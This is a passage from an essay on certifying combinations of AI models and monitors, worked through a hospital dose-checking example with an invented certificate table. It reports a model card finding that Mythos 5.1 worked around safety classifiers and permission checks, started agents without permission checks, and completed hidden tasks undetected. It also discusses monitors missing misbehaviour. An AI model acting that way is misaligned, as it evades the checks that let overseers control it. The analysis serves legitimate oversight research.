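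The 5.1 card also reports that Anthropic's internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, usually to finish a user's task. These cases, together with ones in which it started other agents without permission checks, made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs. That figure includes only what the monitoring caught, so it leaves out joint failures, in which the model misbehaves and the monitor misses it. In separate tests, the model was among the best Anthropic had tested at completing hidden tasks without detection.

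Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes closest to a safety case for a combination. It builds one argument from numbered claims about both the models and the protections around them. One claim is that the misalignment Anthropic knows about will do little harm. Another is that monitoring and other measures will probably prevent a catastrophe if a model does misbehave. An appendix describes the monitoring and how Anthropic evaluates it. The headline claims are expressed in terms such as "likely" and "somewhat likely", which may be the best anyone can do for catastrophes that have never happened. The hospital can ask for rates instead, because it sees unsafe doses every day.

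### What outside assessors can see

In late 2026, two developers let outside assessors examine their systems much more closely. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from the nonprofit evaluator METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

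METR's main published result from Anthropic that autumn, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI speeds up the company's own research and did not measure the monitors. METR had also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year. Such reviews let an assessor judge a company's account of its monitors, but they provide weaker evidence than running the monitors on the models' failures.

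OpenAI's agreements cover monitoring more explicitly. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors of its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

METR will have access to the monitoring records from OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It will look for joint failures, in which the model misbehaved and OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed it. OpenAI has also agreed in principle to a further METR assessment of the monitors themselves.

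Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at the company examining, among other things, whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind a model's attempt to undermine its oversight. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's own alignment tests capture behavior such as deception.

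Critics consider the access too narrow. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think it falls far short of what OpenAI promised, and Mowshowitz agrees. Apollo Research, for example, can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

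A hospital that builds on one of these models would gain little directly, because OpenAI's first assessments concern training and use inside the company and won't produce a miss rate for the hospital's monitor. None of these assessors issues a certificate, but their methods are useful for drawing one up. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify each one. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses whole companies, and METR designed the assessment to be repeated periodically, without waiting for a product release.

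### The contents of a composite certificate

The table shows a certificate for the hospital, filled in with invented results. The middle column shows which items existing schemes already require and which follow from the evidence on learned models. The hospital has replaced its first monitor with a better one and added a fixed table of maximum doses.

| Item | Where it comes from | Entry in the hospital's certificate |
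|---|---|---|
| Claim and setting | Existing: safety cases, Common Criteria | Unsafe doses reach doctors on fewer than 1 query in 1,000, for adult inpatients at this hospital |
| Fixed versions | Existing: Common Criteria. Inferred: thresholds, instructions and fallback models | Assistant 4.2 and its instructions; monitor 2.1 with threshold 0.31; explainer 1.6; dose table of 1 September; the doctor's screen; blocked doses go to a pharmacist |
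| Shared data and base models | Inferred from studies of shared errors. ISO 26262's search for common causes of failure is a partial precedent | Different base models; both developers used the same national prescription records; different pharmacists labelled each training set |
| Stand-alone results and assumptions | Existing: Common Criteria, safety elements out of context | Assistant: 195 unsafe doses in 19,500 queries. Monitor: misses 3% of its supplier's collection; assumes adults and metric units |
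| Measured joint failures | Inferred | Monitor missed 13 of the assistant's 195 unsafe doses, or 6.7% (plausible range 4% to 11%) |
| Whole-system tests | Existing: Common Criteria, ISO 26262. Inferred: the pass marks and the trial's shuffled reasons | 11 unsafe doses reached the doctor, against a limit of 12; 350 of 19,305 safe doses blocked, or 1.8%. Doctors accepted 41% of wrong doses with the explainer's reasons, 49% with shuffled reasons and 50% with none |
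| Expiry and retest | Existing: an expiry date. Inferred: most of the retest conditions | 12 months, or sooner after a change on the retest list or an unusual number of blocked doses |
| Responsible party | Existing: product law, ISO 26262 | The assistant's maker, for the whole combination; the hospital, for reporting changes in its records and laboratory units |
| Withheld evidence | METR's practice; its use in a certificate is inferred | The assessor saw the monitor's test collection, but the assistant's maker did not. Neither saw the base models' training data |
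| Learned tools used by the assessor | Inferred from tool qualification | A language model suggested doses for pharmacists to recheck |

The lines on stand-alone results and joint failures are most useful together. If the supplier's 3% miss rate had carried over, the monitor would have missed about six of the 195 unsafe doses. It missed 13, so this assistant's errors are harder for the monitor to catch than those in the supplier's collection. The fixed dose table caught two of the 13, leaving 11 that got past both checks. At 95% confidence, the true rate of such failures is at most about 0.093% of queries, just within the claimed limit.

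The certificate should report the 11 wrong doses that got through separately from the 41% of wrong doses that doctors accepted. Multiplying the two to estimate that four or five wrong doses would reach patients would repeat the mistake of separate certification, with the doctor as the second checker. Doses that got past the assistant's training, the monitor and the dose table may also be the hardest for a doctor to recognize. The trial can't test whether they are, because it needs hundreds of wrong doses and only 11 got through.

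The 12-month period is a judgement. The smart-card rules allow at most 18 months because attacks improve, while the hospital's evidence becomes outdated as patients, drugs and record-keeping change. A legal certificate for a product like this one can last up to five years under the AI Act, so the certifier would have to write the shorter period into the conditions.

A certificate can also become wrong before it expires, even if nobody notices a change. Locherer and colleagues recommend *safety performance indicators*, measurements that check after release whether a claim in the safety argument still holds. Their example is a system that detects people, where five missed detections in successive frames would show that the argument has failed. Because the hospital can't count missed unsafe doses as they happen, it can count blocks instead. In the certification test, the checks blocked 534 of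 19,500 doses, or about 274 per 10,000 queries. Chance alone would rarely move that number below 225 or above 325, so a month outside this range should lead to a partial retest. A normal month is only weak reassurance, because a new kind of error that the monitor never catches would not change the count.

Each entry also limits what the certificate covers. The monitor's supplier can't advertise the 6.7% figure to a hospital that uses a different assistant, and this hospital can't extend the claim to its children's ward. Naming the assistant's maker as the responsible party gives that company a reason to enforce these limits.

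Anisetti and colleagues propose an alternative that covers how developers made a model as well as how it behaves, with separate evidence from examining the training data, the training process and the finished model. In one demonstration, they certified the training process of a spam filter because deliberately corrupting some training labels changed the filter's accuracy by only 0.3, below the limit of 5. Such evidence would strengthen the entries on stand-alone results and shared data. But Anisetti and colleagues keep the three examinations independent and leave open how to merge the results with certificates for the conventional parts of a system. Adding a second learned model makes merging harder, since good training data for each model doesn't rule out shared mistakes.

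### Cost and supplier secrecy

Pharmacists' time is the largest cost that grows with the number of pairings. A pharmacist's mark on an assistant's dose applies whichever monitor checks that dose, so an assessor could have one set of doses marked for each assistant and run every monitor on it. With ten assistants and ten monitors on sale, the marking would take 3,250 hours, at 325 hours a set, instead of the 32,500 needed to start afresh with each of the 100 pairings. After the first pairing for each assistant, the other 90 would need computing time but no more marking, which is a strong practical argument for composite certification.

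The marks apply only to patients like those in the collection, so a children's hospital would need its own collection. Hospitals with similar patients could share one, if privacy law allows it. The collection would then have to be kept secret from all 20 suppliers, and the limit on attempts would have to apply to them all. The trial with doctors is also hard to share, because it depends on the explainer and the screen.

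Suppliers' secrecy hinders measuring joint failures less than it hinders the rest of the certificate. An assessor can run a text monitor on the assistant's stored doses without seeing either model's weights or training data. A monitor that reads activations needs access to the assistant's internals, but the assessor can run it on the assistant maker's computers.

The declaration of shared data and base models is harder to get. A supplier may not want competitors to know which model it started from, and products from different companies may still share a base model. Smart-card laboratories handle a similar problem by passing the chip's report to the next laboratory in confidence. The monitor's supplier could likewise tell the assessor in confidence which base model it used, and the certificate would record only whether the two products share one. If the supplier refuses, the measured joint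 failures remain valid for the versions tested, but the assessor has less reason to expect similar results after an update, so a shorter expiry period would be sensible.

The entry on withheld evidence follows METR's example. Without this entry, a certificate would look the same whether the assessor had seen everything or almost nothing. METR reports that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about the acceleration of research. METR was also allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

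### When the assessor uses learned models too

An assessor will be tempted to give 325 hours of marking to a language model. That model is another learned tool, and it may make errors on the same doses as the assistant and the monitor.

Suppose 20 unsafe doses in 19,500 reach the doctor, so the combination should fail. The assessor's model recognizes 95% of unsafe doses in general but only 60% of those that got past the other two models, so it finds only 12 of the 20, and the combination passes. The assessor could have pharmacists recheck a random 3,000 of the doses the model marked as safe, but about a quarter of the time the sample would include none of the eight unsafe doses the model missed. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, they would have to recheck about 6,000, nearly a third of the work the model was supposed to save.

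It is better to use learned tools only where their errors can't help the product pass than to check the assessor's model with another model, which would be open to the same doubt. If pharmacists mark every dose and a language model then suggests marks to reconsider, a bad suggestion wastes a few minutes and a missed one leaves the result unchanged. Errors also can't help the product pass when a model invents difficult patients to add to the random queries. Aviation's tool qualification rules similarly require less of a tool that supplements other checks than of one that replaces them.

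Developers face this problem too. Anthropic's alignment assessment for version 5.1 relies partly on an automated audit of the model's behavior. The card discusses the audit's possible blind spots and includes Claude's review of the assessment. People can check whether any gap Claude points out is real, but a certifier should give little weight to Claude's approval, because Claude may share the blind spots of the model under review.
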